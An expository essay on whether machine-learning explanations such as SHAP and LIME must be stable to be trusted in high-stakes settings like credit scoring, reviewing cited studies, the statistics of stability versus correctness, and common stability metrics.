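# Explanation stability as a condition for trusting interpretable machine learning in high-stakes decisions

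## Explanations of machine learning models, and what it means for one to be stable

Explainable or interpretable machine learning is the study of how to give people readable accounts of why a model produces its outputs. Each account is called an explanation, and it is usually a ranking of the inputs that mattered most. Explanation stability is how much an explanation stays the same when someone repeats the analysis with small changes that should not affect it.

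Credit decisions show why stability matters. Brunet, Anderson and Zemel (2022), in *Implications of Model Indeterminacy for Explanations of Automated Decisions*, trained 100 models to predict which credit card customers would miss a payment. The models had the same design, used the same records, and differed only in the random seed, the number that fixes an algorithm's random choices. For one customer, whom the researchers treated as an applicant, the models largely agreed about the risk but not about the reasons. Under some models, the customer's repayment status in one past month was among the five strongest reasons for the assessment. Under others that were about equally accurate, the same item counted in the opposite direction. The researchers chose a customer whose explanations agreed less than those for about nine in ten customers. Across 1,000 customers, a pair of models gave opposite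 directions to at least one top-five item 9.3 percent of the time on average.

Lenders routinely retrain their credit models to keep up with changes in the economy and in borrowers' habits, according to *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2019). An applicant whose file has not changed could therefore get one reason for a denial in spring and a conflicting one in autumn, even if the new model is no more accurate than the old one.

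Gan, Zikry and Allen (2025), in *Are machine learning interpretations reliable?*, hold that an explanation must be stable to be reliable, and reliable to be trusted. Are they right that it must stay roughly the same under small changes before a lender, a doctor or a scientist may base a decision on it, and if so, changes to what?

### Models, features and importance scores

A machine learning model is a mathematical function that turns the description of a case into an output, such as a borrower's description into a probability of default. The items in the description (income, age, months since the last missed payment) are called features. A training algorithm produces the function by starting from a general form with many adjustable numbers and setting those numbers so that the outputs match the outcomes in past records as closely as possible.

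Training involves chance in several ways. The model's parameters often start at random values, and the algorithm often works through the records in random order. The selection of records in the training data is also partly accidental. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) notes that, for credit scores, running the same training code on different subsets of the data yields different models. Retraining repeats this process, so it can produce a different model.

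Some of the resulting functions are far too large to read. XGBoost, a method common in credit scoring, adds together the outputs of many decision trees, and a neural network passes its inputs through thousands or millions of multiplications. People call such models black boxes because they can see every number inside and still not know why an applicant was rejected. This creates a demand for feature importance, also called attribution, which gives each feature a number for how much it contributed to an output or to the model's accuracy.

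SHAP is the method that recurs most in this literature. It divides a prediction among the features using Shapley values, a rule from game theory for sharing out the proceeds of joint work. To treat a feature as absent, the software replaces the applicant's value with values from other people's records, which together form the background data. Write $v(S)$ for the model's average output when only the features in the set $S$ keep the applicant's own values. With $d$ features in total, the Shapley value of feature $i$ is

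$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl(v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)\bigr),$$

which is the change in output from adding feature $i$, averaged over all the orders in which one could add the features.

Suppose a model predicts an applicant's risk of default from two features, her payment history and her savings. The predicted risk is 20 percent with both features absent, 14 percent with only payment history present, 30 percent with only savings, and 22 percent with both. Payment history lowers the risk by 6 points if it is added first and by 8 if it is added second, so its Shapley value is the average, −7. Savings raises the risk by 10 points if added first and by 8 if added second, so its value is +9. The two values add up to +2, the difference between 20 and 22. Each additional feature doubles the number of sets, so the usual software estimates the full sum by sampling.

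LIME makes many slightly altered copies of the input and records the model's output for each. It then fits a simple model, usually a weighted sum, to those outputs, with copies closer to the original counting more. The simple model's weights are the explanation.

Permutation importance measures how much a model's accuracy drops when an analyst shuffles one feature's values among all the cases in a dataset. In a lending dataset, for example, shuffling income gives each borrower someone else's income. A large drop in accuracy means that the model depends heavily on that feature.

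Saliency maps come from work on images. For each pixel, the method computes how much the model's output would change if that pixel changed slightly (the gradient), and displays the results as a heat map over the picture. The same calculation works on a table of financial data, with features in place of pixels.

These methods differ in scope. SHAP, LIME and saliency maps give local explanations, which concern a single prediction, such as one applicant's refusal. Permutation importance gives a global explanation, which concerns the model's behaviour over a whole dataset. Analysts can also build global scores from local ones. Lin and Wang (2025), in *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management*, add up each feature's absolute SHAP values over all customers and rank the totals. These totals are a poor guide to any one customer, because a feature that decides a few cases and barely affects the rest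 can rank far down the global list.

Some models need no separate explanation. A logistic regression gives each feature a fixed weight, and a short decision tree is a flow chart that a loan officer could follow. Li (2026), in *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful*, notes that such models remain competitive in credit scoring. Subhash, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *What Makes a Good Explanation?*, treat such a model as its own explanation. Post-hoc explanations, which include all four methods above, come from a second procedure applied to a finished model and can misdescribe that model.

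The other group is usually called "intrinsic", but the label is applied loosely. Gan and colleagues count XGBoost as intrinsic because it has built-in importance scores, though nobody could read its trees. Even a readable model can have unstable explanations. If an analyst retrains a decision tree on a slightly different sample, the split at its root may change.

### Three kinds of stability

Subhash and colleagues, who surveyed the mathematical definitions, report that researchers may use "robustness", "stability" or even "fidelity" for the same property. Gan and colleagues define stability as consistency under small random changes to the data or the algorithm. That definition covers several quite different experiments, which the following table groups by what varies.

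| Kind of stability | What changes between two explanations | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Rerun stability | The explanation method's random choices | The trained model and the input |
| Input stability | The input, very slightly | The trained model and the explanation method |
| Retraining stability | The trained model, through a new random seed or resampled training data | The task, the training procedure, the input and the explanation method |

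Rerun stability is the narrowest of these. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) illustrates its absence with a neural network that refuses a loan, with high confidence, to an applicant called Alice. One run of SHAP lists her credit amount, existing credit lines and loan duration as the top three features. Another run, on the same network and application, lists her savings, checking account and credit history instead. The results differ because each run draws a fresh sample of background records (100 in these experiments) and may also sample the sets of features it tries. A method with no random steps, such as a plain saliency map, returns the same answer every time and so has perfect rerun stability.

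Input stability requires that similar inputs to the same model get similar explanations. Two applicants whose files differ only by a few dollars of income, for example, should get nearly the same explanation. Subhash and colleagues argue that this matters because users tend to assume that an explanation for one case also applies to similar cases, and they may act wrongly if it does not. The standard applies only to local explanations, because a global explanation does not depend on any single input.

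Retraining stability concerns explanations of different models, because retraining changes the model itself. Lin and Wang trained 100 XGBoost models on records of 30,000 credit card accounts in Taiwan, with identical settings but different seeds, and compared the resulting SHAP rankings. The models predicted default almost equally well, each with a 77.4 to 78.1 percent chance of ranking a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen non-defaulter. Gan and colleagues instead varied the data, training each method on 100 random splits of the same dataset. A lender who retrains on a new year of records changes both the seed and the data. Borrowers' behaviour may also have changed, and some changes in the explanation may reflect that.

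A Rashomon set is a group of models that predict about equally well on the same data but may work differently inside. It is named after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. Brunet and colleagues distinguish models that differ only in their random seed from the wider group that also differ in type or settings. In both groups, the developer cannot choose between the models based on the data alone.

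Keeping these kinds of stability apart in an experiment takes care. If a researcher retrains a model and reruns SHAP with fresh samples, either step could change the ranking. Brunet and colleagues reused the same SHAP samples for every model, so that two models with identical outputs would get identical explanations. Hwang and colleagues used separate seeds for training and for the explainer and varied one at a time, though they concede that the explainer's seed did not control all of its internal sampling. They also point out that a change after retraining may reflect a real difference between two models, whereas a change between reruns on one model cannot.

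Stability is also separate from agreement between methods. SHAP and LIME may each be stable even if they rank one model's features differently for the same applicant.

### Faithful to the model, true of the world

Gan and colleagues compare stability with four related terms. Stability concerns how sensitive the results are to random changes in the data or the algorithm. Reproducibility means getting the same results from rerunning the pipeline on the same data. Replicability, in their usage, means that others can easily run the code and pipeline on unseen data. Generalizability, which they also call predictability, means getting similar results on unseen data. Reliability means that the results resemble the ground truth.

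Of these five, only reliability concerns correctness. Because researchers can rarely observe the true interpretation, Gan and colleagues measure stability as a practical stand-in, but they blur the two terms when they report low stability scores as low reliability. The definition of reliability also doesn't specify whether the ground truth is about the model or the part of the world that the model predicts.

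Faithfulness is an explanation's correctness about the model. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) define it in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* as the extent to which an explanation accurately represents the model's behaviour for a particular input. For an explanation that lists income first to be faithful, income must have moved that model's output most. Truth about the world is a separate requirement, met only if the relation that the explanation reports holds among real borrowers, patients or molecules, whatever the model does.

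An explanation can be faithful to a model and still be wrong about the world. An image recognition system from 2017 learned to identify horses by a copyright tag that appeared on many of the horse pictures in its data. An explanation that highlights the tag is faithful to the system, but false as an account of what makes something a horse. An explanation that highlights the legs and mane would describe horses correctly but be wrong about the system. Researchers call the tag a spurious feature, meaning one that is correlated with the right answer in the data but has nothing to do with it. A developer who wants to repair the system needs the faithful explanation, because an unfaithful one, as Shanklin and colleagues observe of such cases, could hide the source of the error and misdirect the repair.

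Writers use the word "faithfulness" in different ways. Li uses it for closeness to the true relationships between features and outcomes in the data, which is much closer to truth about the world. In a simulation, he generated 10,000 artificial credit scores from a formula that set the true importance of each feature: 37.5 for credit inquiries, 31.25 for length of history, 25 for the share of available credit in use and 24 for past delinquencies. He then trained five types of model, all with low error, and applied SHAP to each. All five rankings put inquiries first and history second, but two put delinquencies above credit use, a mild mistake given how close their true values are. Those two rankings may still describe their own models correctly, even though they get the formula wrong.

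Outside a simulation, there is no formula to check an explanation against. Researchers in genomics and materials science still use explanations to learn about nature. *But Are You Sure?* warns that when several models are nearly optimal, explaining one of them may reveal little about the process that generated the data.

### What makes a setting high-stakes

*Consistent Explanations in the Face of Model Indeterminacy via Ensembling* (Ley, Tang and colleagues, 2023) defines high-stakes scenarios as those where decisions substantially affect individuals and society. Health care, finance and criminal justice are the standard examples, and Gan and colleagues add drug discovery, national security and climate science. The explanation of a refused mortgage or a cancer diagnosis matters more than that of a film recommendation, because people use it to contest the decision or to choose what to do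 next.

American law requires lenders to explain adverse actions. *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (2022) describes these as refusing credit on roughly the terms requested, closing an account or worsening its terms, or refusing to raise a credit limit. The lender must then give the applicant clear reasons or tell her that she may ask for them. In medicine, the reader is more often a clinician, who may use an explanation to check whether a diagnosis rests on medically relevant evidence. Shanklin and colleagues warn that if the explanation is unfaithful, the clinician could rely on the diagnosis for the wrong reasons.

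Which errors do the most harm also depends on the reader. A refused applicant who acts on a listed reason needs the model's output to change when she does, so a wrong reason on the list harms her. Subhash and colleagues contrast her with a scientist studying a model of protein interactions, who can use knowledge of the field to rule out a few false leads but is harmed more when the explanation omits a real interaction.

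## The argument that an explanation must be stable before it can be trusted

A lender can check a model's predictions by waiting to see who defaults, but no later event reveals how much of a prediction was really due to income. Gan and colleagues start from this difference. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. People can rarely observe the correct explanation, so they cannot check an explanation against it.
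2. An explanation that changes a lot under small, irrelevant changes to the analysis cannot be reliable, meaning close to the correct one.
3. An explanation deserves trust only if it is reliable.
4. Therefore, an analyst must show that an explanation is stable before anyone trusts it.

Premises 2 and 3 already imply that nobody should trust an unstable explanation. Premise 1 explains why the stability test has to come first. Analysts usually can't compare an explanation with the correct one, and instability is one of the few faults they can detect without knowing the right answer. If they could make that comparison, a close match would be enough to justify trust, and they could skip the test. Premise 1 is strongest for explanations of the world, because an analyst who only wants to know what a model does can experiment on the model.

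Gan and colleagues word premise 2 more cautiously, writing that an explanation which changes dramatically is "unlikely to be reliable". Their appendix also defines a reliable explanation in a second way, as one that analysts would get again, at least roughly, from new data of the same kind. Under that definition, premise 2 is true by definition, but premise 3 becomes the claim that trust requires stability. Since that claim is what is in dispute, the argument is interesting only if reliability means correctness.

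To support premise 3, Gan and colleagues point to science, where nobody should accept a finding that fails in repeated experiments. They apply the same standard to decisions in health care, finance and public policy, and recommend that researchers report the stability of explanations alongside the accuracy of predictions.

They describe stability both as a "prerequisite" for reliability and as a "practical proxy" for it. The argument supports only the first description. If stability is a prerequisite, instability counts against an explanation, but a stable explanation may still be wrong. Using stability as a proxy also requires evidence that stable explanations are usually correct, and none of the premises provides it.

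### Yu's stability principle

The argument grew out of a broader view about statistics. In *Stability*, the statistician Bin Yu (2013) argued that scientific results must be reproducible and, at a minimum, should survive "reasonable" changes to the data and the model. In *Interpretable Machine Learning for Discovery*, Allen, Gan and Zheng (2023) applied the same standard to machine learning, arguing that explanations lead to accurate discoveries only if they are replicable and reliable. They cited Yu's later work in support.

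Yu's main example came from brain imaging. Her group worked with a Berkeley neuroscience laboratory that recorded the brain activity of three people watching film clips. For each voxel, a cube of brain about a millimetre across, the researchers built a model to predict its signal from visual features of the clip, such as an edge at a certain place and angle. They used the lasso, a form of regression that gives most features a weight of exactly zero. The remaining features serve as an explanation of what the voxel responds to.

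The lasso has a setting that controls how many features remain, and analysts usually choose the value that gives the best predictions on data held back from training. Yu considered the resulting feature lists too unstable for scientific use, because the lasso can select different features on different samples when the features are correlated. She reasoned that experimenters make a judgment call when they record for two hours rather than ten minutes less, so a feature that seems to drive a voxel should not disappear when someone removes a small part of the data.

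She and her co-author Lim devised a rule that favours the setting at which models fitted to different parts of the data agree best. Across 2,088 voxels, the rule cut the average number of selected features from 58.8 to 24.3, while the average correlation between predicted and actual signals fell only from 0.506 to 0.499.

Nobody knows the true features for a voxel, so the shorter lists don't prove that the rule picked the right ones. The rule also compares the models' predicted signals rather than their lists of features. Simulations provide better evidence because the researchers know which features matter. In Lim and Yu's simulations, the rule greatly reduced the share of false features among those selected, but it missed somewhat more of the true ones.

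Yu accepts that testing a result on smaller samples makes weak effects harder to detect, and she thinks such caution may even be desirable when scientists so often claim too much. But Subhash and colleagues describe a scientist studying protein interactions who loses more from a missing interaction than from a few false leads. For that scientist, a strict demand for stability could make an explanation worse.

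Yu and Kumbier (2019), in *Veridical Data Science*, turned the idea into a general framework with three principles: predictability, computability (the analysis must be feasible to run) and stability, which they call "a prerequisite for knowledge". They write the result, such as a list of selected features or a saliency map, as $\mathcal{T}(D,\lambda)$, where $D$ is the data and $\lambda$ is the model or algorithm. Analysts first discard the models that predict poorly, because stability alone does not check a result against reality. They then recompute the result for each remaining model on each altered version of the data and report how much it varies.

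In one of Yu and Kumbier's examples, a biologist wants to know which molecules regulate a gene. She must decide how to normalise her measurements and whether to use logistic regression or a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees. These choices don't affect the gene, so if a molecule appears important under one reasonable choice and unimportant under another, she cannot tell whether she has found a fact about the gene or a side effect of her method. Yu and Kumbier would have her draw only the conclusions that hold under all the reasonable choices.

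Deciding which changes are reasonable requires judgment. Yu and Kumbier accept this, and hold that a result can be trusted only as far as the changes it has survived are justified. The word "irrelevant" in premise 2 needs the same kind of justification, because calling a change irrelevant means claiming that it does not change the correct answer.

### What disagreement proves when there is one right answer

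Suppose that there is a single correct answer and that two runs of an analysis disagree about it. Income accounts for 0.40 of the total importance in one run and 0.16 in the other. Call these estimates $e_1$ and $e_2$, and call the correct share $t$. The triangle inequality, the rule that a detour is never shorter than the direct route, gives

$$|e_1 - e_2| \le |e_1 - t| + |t - e_2|.$$

The left side is the difference between the runs, $d = 0.24$, and the right side is the sum of their errors. The errors therefore add up to at least 0.24, so at least one run is off by $d/2 = 0.12$ or more. If the correct share is 0.28, both runs are off by 0.12. If it is 0.40, the first run is correct and the second is off by 0.24.

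The same reasoning applies to whole explanations if the distance between them obeys the triangle inequality. One such distance is the share of feature pairs that two rankings put in opposite orders. If two rankings disagree on 30 percent of the pairs, at least one of them has 15 percent or more in the wrong order.

This proves a precise version of premise 2. If a user can tolerate an error of at most $\varepsilon$, a gap of more than $2\varepsilon$ between two runs shows that at least one of them is unacceptable. For a lender who can tolerate an error of 0.05 in income's share, a gap of 0.24 is therefore enough to show this, but a gap of 0.10 is not. The gap doesn't show which run is unacceptable, though, and two runs give little evidence of how often such errors occur.

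Liu and Udell (2020), in *Impact of Accuracy on Model Interpretations*, give a bound that uses many runs. Suppose that income ranks above savings in 70 percent of runs and below it in the other 30 percent. If income really is more important, a single run gets the order right 70 percent of the time. If savings is more important, a single run is right only 30 percent of the time. Either way, it is right at most 70 percent of the time. In general, if $r$ is the ranking from one run and $r^*$ is the correct ranking, then

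$$P(r = r^*) \le \max_q P(r = q),$$

where $q$ ranges over all possible rankings. No ranking can turn up more often than the most common one, and that includes the correct ranking.

Liu and Udell applied this bound to 25 datasets. In 200 trials on each, they retrained several kinds of model on random resamples and measured how often the most common set of top-three ranks appeared. They offer this frequency as a metric of "trueness", but it is only an upper bound, because a method that returned the same wrong top three every time would get a perfect score.

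A third calculation separates what repeated runs can reveal from what they cannot. Let $e$ be the share that a randomly chosen run assigns to income, and let $m$ be its average over all runs. To find the expected squared error, write $e - t$ as $(e - m) + (m - t)$ and expand the square:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(e-t)^2\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[(e-m)^2\big] + 2(m-t)\,\mathbb{E}[e-m] + (m-t)^2.$$

The middle term is zero, because $m$ is the average of $e$. This leaves

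$$\mathbb{E}\big[(e-t)^2\big] = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[(e-m)^2\big]}_{\text{variance}} + \underbrace{(m-t)^2}_{\text{bias}^2}.$$

Variance measures how widely the runs scatter around their average, and bias is the distance from that average to the correct answer. Suppose half of all runs give 0.40, half give 0.16, and the correct share is 0.20. The average is 0.28, so the variance is $0.12^2 = 0.0144$ and the squared bias is $0.08^2 = 0.0064$. The expected squared error is their sum, 0.0208.

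An analyst can estimate the variance without knowing the correct answer. For two independent runs, the expected squared difference is exactly twice the variance:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(e_1-e_2)^2\big] = 2\,\mathbb{E}\big[(e-m)^2\big].$$

The correct share $t$ does not appear in this equation, so comparing runs cannot reveal the bias. A stability test can therefore limit the variance but not the bias. If every run gave 0.40 while the correct share was 0.20, the variance would be zero and the squared error 0.04, almost twice that of the unstable analysis above. Averaging many runs doesn't reduce the bias either, only the variance.

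Premise 2 therefore holds when there is one right answer, because a large variance guarantees a large expected error. The calculation also confirms that stability does not indicate correctness unless there is a separate reason to think the bias is small.

### Robustness as a sign of real patterns

Philosophers of science have reached a similar view. *Robustness in Machine Learning Explanations* (Hancox-Li, 2020) draws on a tradition, usually traced to the biologist Richard Levins, that treats robustness as a sign that a result is real. In this sense, an explanation is robust if people can reach it in several ways that are at least partly independent. This is broader than stability as Gan and colleagues define it, because those ways can include different types of model and different explanation methods.

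Hancox-Li, who worked at the bank Capital One, begins by asking whether an explanation is supposed to explain only the model or also the real patterns it captures, such as the tendency of people who repaid past loans to repay future ones. Hancox-Li argues that robustness matters to the extent that people want to learn about real patterns, and takes three reasons for this from the philosophical literature.

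One reason to require stability is that models rest on assumptions that may be false. If several models with different assumptions yield the same result, that result does not depend on the assumptions that differ. Another reason is that data contain errors. If an explanation stays the same when an applicant's recorded income changes slightly, a recording error of that size does no harm.

The remaining reason is that several mediocre methods can support a conclusion better than one good method, if they are independent. A single line of reasoning fails if any of its steps fails. If it has three independent steps, each with a 5 percent chance of error, the chance of at least one error is about 14 percent. By contrast, a result that several independent methods agree on is wrong only if all of them are wrong. If three methods each have a 20 percent chance of being wrong, the chance that all three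 are wrong is $0.2^3$, or 0.8 percent.

The multiplication is valid only if the methods fail independently, which is hard to guarantee in machine learning. A hundred models trained with the same code on the same records share any flaw in those records. If a copyright tag appears on most of the horse pictures, all of the models may learn to rely on it, and their agreement would be weak evidence about horses. Hancox-Li notes that it is an open question in what sense the models in a Rashomon set are independent.

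In 1993, the philosophers Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober raised a related doubt about Levins's original idea. When several theoretical models lead to the same theorem, its support still comes from the models' assumptions, not from observation. Hancox-Li replies that this is less of a worry in machine learning because the models are built on empirical data. The data do provide some evidence, but they don't make the models' errors independent. Agreement between models trained on separately collected data would be much stronger evidence than agreement between models retrained on one dataset.

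Hancox-Li concedes that if people care only about the current model and its predictions, it may not matter whether an explanation reflects a real pattern. A programmer checking that a model's arithmetic works as intended needs to know what that model does, even if an equally accurate model would do something else. A company may likewise want only to tell customers how it processed their data.

The concession covers fewer cases than it seems to. A programmer who wants to improve the model needs to know which patterns are real in order to decide what data to collect and how to combine features. The audience matters too. An experienced data scientist knows that the developers could have chosen another model with different reasons for its decisions. Someone who was refused a higher credit limit probably doesn't know this, and is likely to take the explanation as a justification of the decision.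 Hancox-Li argues that giving such a person only one explanation, when a hundred others would have served as well, is misleading even if it describes the lender's model correctly.

Unstable explanations also create a moral hazard, since an organisation can choose the one that suits it. Hancox-Li cites an analysis of criminal records in which, among the most accurate models, those that relied more on race relied less on criminal history. A company could pick a model that makes race look unimportant and truthfully report how that model works. The public would not learn that equally accurate models rely more on race.

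An experiment by Himabindu Lakkaraju and Osbert Bastani, which Hancox-Li describes, suggests that choosing which explanation to show people can make a model seem more acceptable. The researchers generated several explanations of one model that predicted whether to release defendants on bail. Participants found the explanations that left out race and gender much more acceptable than those that included them, although all of the explanations matched the model's predictions about equally well.

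Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist who argues for readable models, considers it an advantage to have many good models, because an expert can choose one that makes sense without losing accuracy. Hancox-Li agrees when the expert bases the choice on knowledge of the subject. But when features are causally entangled, several models are often consistent with that knowledge, and the organisation still has to choose among them.

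The moral hazard doesn't depend on any explanation being wrong, so it is a reason to care about instability even in the cases that the concession sets aside. But it supports a different remedy from the one Gan and colleagues propose. Without making the explanations more stable, a lender could remove the temptation by committing to a model and a random seed before seeing any explanations, or could disclose how much the explanations vary across good models.

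### The premise that the correct answer stays fixed

The calculations above all use a single correct answer, $t$, for every run. Suppose instead that the two runs have different correct answers, $t_1$ and $t_2$. The triangle inequality then becomes

$$|e_1-e_2| \le |e_1-t_1| + |t_1-t_2| + |t_2-e_2|.$$

The two errors now only have to add up to at least the gap between the runs minus the gap between the correct answers. If income's share is 0.40 for one model and 0.16 for its replacement, and the replacement relies on income that much less, both explanations can be free of error.

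The argument therefore also requires that the correct explanation stay the same when the analyst varies the data, the input or the algorithm. Whether it does depends on what varies and on what the explanation is about. Rerunning SHAP on the same model and applicant leaves the correct explanation unchanged, so a large difference between the runs means that at least one of them is wrong. When a lender retrains the model, the link between income and default among real borrowers stays the same, but the way the model uses income may change. When the input changes slightly, even the same model may produce the two outputs for different reasons.

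In scientific discovery, the premise usually holds. Yu wanted to know what drives a voxel's response, and Allen and colleagues require that both the model and the explanation method capture the process that generated the data. That process doesn't depend on which records are in the training set, so the instability that Gan and colleagues found by retraining on random splits counts directly against explanations of it. But an applicant who asks why a particular model refused her is asking about that model, which may change with every split.

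## How stability is measured

A stability test produces several explanations of the same prediction or dataset and measures how much they differ. The analyst decides what to vary, by how much and how often, and computes an explanation for each version. The analyst then scores how similar the explanations are, usually in pairs, and compares the scores with a baseline, such as the similarity of random rankings.

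### Setting up the test

Gan and colleagues tested retraining stability by training the models on 70 percent of the records in each of their 100 random splits. Any two of these training sets share about 70 percent of their records, so the test is milder than retraining on newly collected data. *Stabilizing Sparse Cox Model using Clinical Structures in Electronic Medical Records* (2014) instead used the bootstrap, which draws records at random, with replacement, until the new set is as large as the original. A typical bootstrap sample leaves out about 37 percent of the original records and repeats some of the others.

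Testing rerun stability only requires rerunning the explainer with a new seed. To test input stability, the analyst has to choose how much to change the input and justify that choice. A ten-dollar change in an applicant's recorded income could be a rounding error, but a change of ten thousand dollars may describe a different kind of borrower.

$R$ runs give $R(R-1)/2$ pairs to compare, so 5 runs give 10 pairs and 20 give 190. The pairs are not independent, since one unusual run among five affects four of the ten pairs. Computing time often limits the number of runs. Hwang and colleagues needed about 24 hours on a graphics processor to run SHAP once for 9,000 borrowers. Gan and colleagues stopped any method that took more than 12 hours for one repeat, which ruled out Shapley values on datasets with very many features.

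### Comparing two rankings

Analysts usually rank features by the size of their scores, ignoring plus and minus signs. Many then compare only the top $k$ features, because readers care most about those. If $R_k$ and $S_k$ are the sets of top $k$ features in two rankings, their Jaccard similarity is the number of features in both sets divided by the number in at least one:

$$J_k = \frac{|R_k \cap S_k|}{|R_k \cup S_k|}.$$

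Suppose one run ranks features A, B and C at the top, in that order, and another ranks B, A and D. The two lists share two features and contain four distinct features in total, so their Jaccard similarity is 2/4, or 0.5. Replacing one feature out of three therefore halves the score, from 1 to 0.5.

Jaccard similarity ignores the order within the top $k$. Average overlap takes the order into account by computing the shared fraction at every depth $d$ from 1 to $k$ and averaging the results:

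$$AO_k = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{d=1}^{k}\frac{|R_d \cap S_d|}{d}.$$

In the example, the lists share no features at depth 1, both at depth 2 and two of three at depth 3, so the average overlap is $(0 + 1 + 2/3)/3$, or about 0.56. If the second run had ranked A, B and D instead, the average overlap would rise to 0.89, but the Jaccard similarity would stay at 0.5.

For complete rankings, the most widely used measure is Spearman's rank correlation, according to *A comparative study on feature selection for a risk prediction model* (2024). With $n$ features and no ties, it is

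$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i \delta_i^2}{n(n^2-1)},$$

where $\delta_i$ is the difference between feature $i$'s two ranks. It equals 1 for identical rankings, averages 0 for unrelated ones and reaches −1 when one ranking is the reverse of the other. Kendall's tau has the same range and equals 1 minus twice the share of feature pairs that the two rankings put in opposite orders.

Gan and colleagues avoid whole-list measures such as Spearman's correlation because they give the top and bottom of the ranking equal weight. With ten features, swapping the third and fourth lowers Spearman's correlation only to 0.99 but cuts the top-three Jaccard similarity to 0.5. Reversing the bottom five lowers the correlation to 0.76, even though the top three stay the same.

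None of these measures changes when a feature's sign flips. If savings has a score of +0.20 in one run and −0.20 in another, it keeps its rank, although one explanation counts it against the applicant and the other counts it in her favour. The Euclidean distance between the two lists of scores,

$$D(\phi,\phi') = \sqrt{\sum_i (\phi_i-\phi'_i)^2},$$

does register the change, and equals 0.40 if all the other scores stay the same.

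### Judging the score

Analysts usually average the similarity over all pairs of runs, which can hide very different patterns. If four of five runs give the same top three features and the fifth gives three others, six pairs score 1 and four score 0, so the average is 0.6 even though no two runs partly agree.

The average also means little without a baseline. Two lists of three features, each picked at random from the same ten, have an average Jaccard similarity of about 0.20, so a score of 0.5 is well above chance. With only four features to choose from, any two top-three lists must share at least two, so 0.5 is the lowest possible score and random lists average about 0.63.

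Kuncheva, in *A Stability Index for Feature Selection*, proposed a measure that corrects for this. If two lists of $k$ features out of $n$ have $r$ features in common, the index is

$$K = \frac{rn - k^2}{k(n-k)}.$$

Random lists share $k^2/n$ features on average, so their average index is zero. For the lists A, B, C and B, A, D, the index is 0.52 with ten features in total and −0.33 with four. Researchers have proposed many other measures, and Nogueira, Sechidis and Brown (2018) note in *On the Stability of Feature Selection Algorithms* that each has its own motivation and justification.

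Scoring above chance is a weak result, because a random ranking contains no information about the model. A lender needs a stricter limit on variation, which depends on what the applicant will do with the explanation.

### The local Lipschitz estimate

Rankings can miss gradual changes in an explanation, and a test with a few random alterations can miss the worst case. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, introduced a measure of input stability that addresses both problems. They borrowed a concept from calculus, Lipschitz continuity, which limits how fast a function can change. If $E(x)$ is the explanation for input $x$, their estimate is

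$$\hat{L}(x) = \max_{\|x'-x\|\le\varepsilon} \frac{\|E(x)-E(x')\|}{\|x-x'\|}.$$

One measure of stability is the largest ratio of change in the explanation to change in the input that a search can find within a distance $\varepsilon$ of the original input. If two inputs are 0.05 apart and their explanations are 0.40 apart, the ratio is 8. Categorical data can't be changed by small amounts, so for such data Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola compared only real cases from the dataset.

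They set $\varepsilon$ to 0.1 and tested LIME, SHAP and several methods designed for neural networks. In one experiment, they added noise to images of handwritten digits. The network's confidence in its answer barely changed, but the explanations changed considerably, and LIME's changed dramatically. In another, they searched for a small alteration to a photograph of a dog that would change its saliency map as much as possible. The network gave the correct breed a probability of 0.7308 before the alteration and 0.7307 after. People could hardly tell the two pictures apart, but the saliency maps looked very different.

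Overall, methods that alter the input, such as LIME, were less stable than gradient-based methods. The researchers allowed only 40 evaluations for LIME and SHAP, compared with 200 for the other methods. Because a limited search can only underestimate the maximum, a more thorough search could only have made LIME and SHAP look worse. However, their random sampling may have inflated the ratio. If LIME gives different weights each time it runs on the same input, the numerator stays above zero as the denominator shrinks, and the ratio can become very large even if changing the input has no effect on the explanation.

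The estimate also depends on the scale of the scores, since doubling every score doubles the ratio. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola accepted that no single value is ideal and used the estimate only to compare methods, but even that requires the methods' scores to be on similar scales. Conti, Parafita and Brando (2026) recount in *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* that Chirag Agarwal and colleagues later proposed using relative changes instead. Agarwal and colleagues also objected that the original measure assumes the model responds similarly to nearby inputs. Two of their versions divide by the change in the model's output or in its internal representation of the input, so an explanation may change more when the model's behaviour does.

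### Small distances, different reasons

Hwang and colleagues show how much the choice of measure matters for SHAP. They used four datasets: credit data on 988 loan applicants, credit data on 45,000 borrowers (Give Me Some Credit), medical records of 392 women for predicting diabetes, and census records of 45,960 people for predicting income. On each dataset they trained five types of model, from a single decision tree to neural networks. They then explained each test case five times, keeping the model fixed but using new background records each time, which gave ten pairs of explanations per case.

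They measured each pair's Euclidean distance and top-three Jaccard similarity, and used simulation to set a threshold for each. For the distance, they twice divided a total importance of 0.4 at random among the features and calculated the typical distance between the two results. For the Jaccard similarity, they randomly reshuffled a single ranking to a limited degree and compared the results. They then counted how many real pairs differed by more than these thresholds.

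The share of such pairs rounded to 0 percent for every dataset and model when measured by Euclidean distance. It was higher when measured by the top-three lists, particularly for FT-Transformer, a neural network designed for tables of data. Its explanations exceeded the threshold in 24 percent of comparisons on the census data, 28 percent on the smaller credit dataset, 30 percent on the diabetes data and 49 percent on Give Me Some Credit. Replacing a single feature in the list was enough to exceed the threshold, so these figures measure how often the list changed.

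The two results are compatible because many features have nearly equal scores. Suppose an applicant's credit history scores 0.031 in one run and 0.030 in the next, while her loan duration rises from 0.030 to 0.031. The distance between the explanations is only about 0.001, but if these features rank third and fourth, the top-three list changes.

The distance threshold was also lenient. For the ten features in Give Me Some Credit, the researchers' formula gives a threshold of about 0.125. If the absolute values of a borrower's scores add up to less than 0.06, even flipping the sign of every score would not reach it. A result of 0 percent is therefore weak evidence of stability for borrowers with small scores.

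For 68 percent of borrowers in Give Me Some Credit, the most important feature also changed across the five runs of SHAP on FT-Transformer, compared with only 8 percent in the smaller credit dataset. Such changes may matter more than a swap between the third and fourth features.

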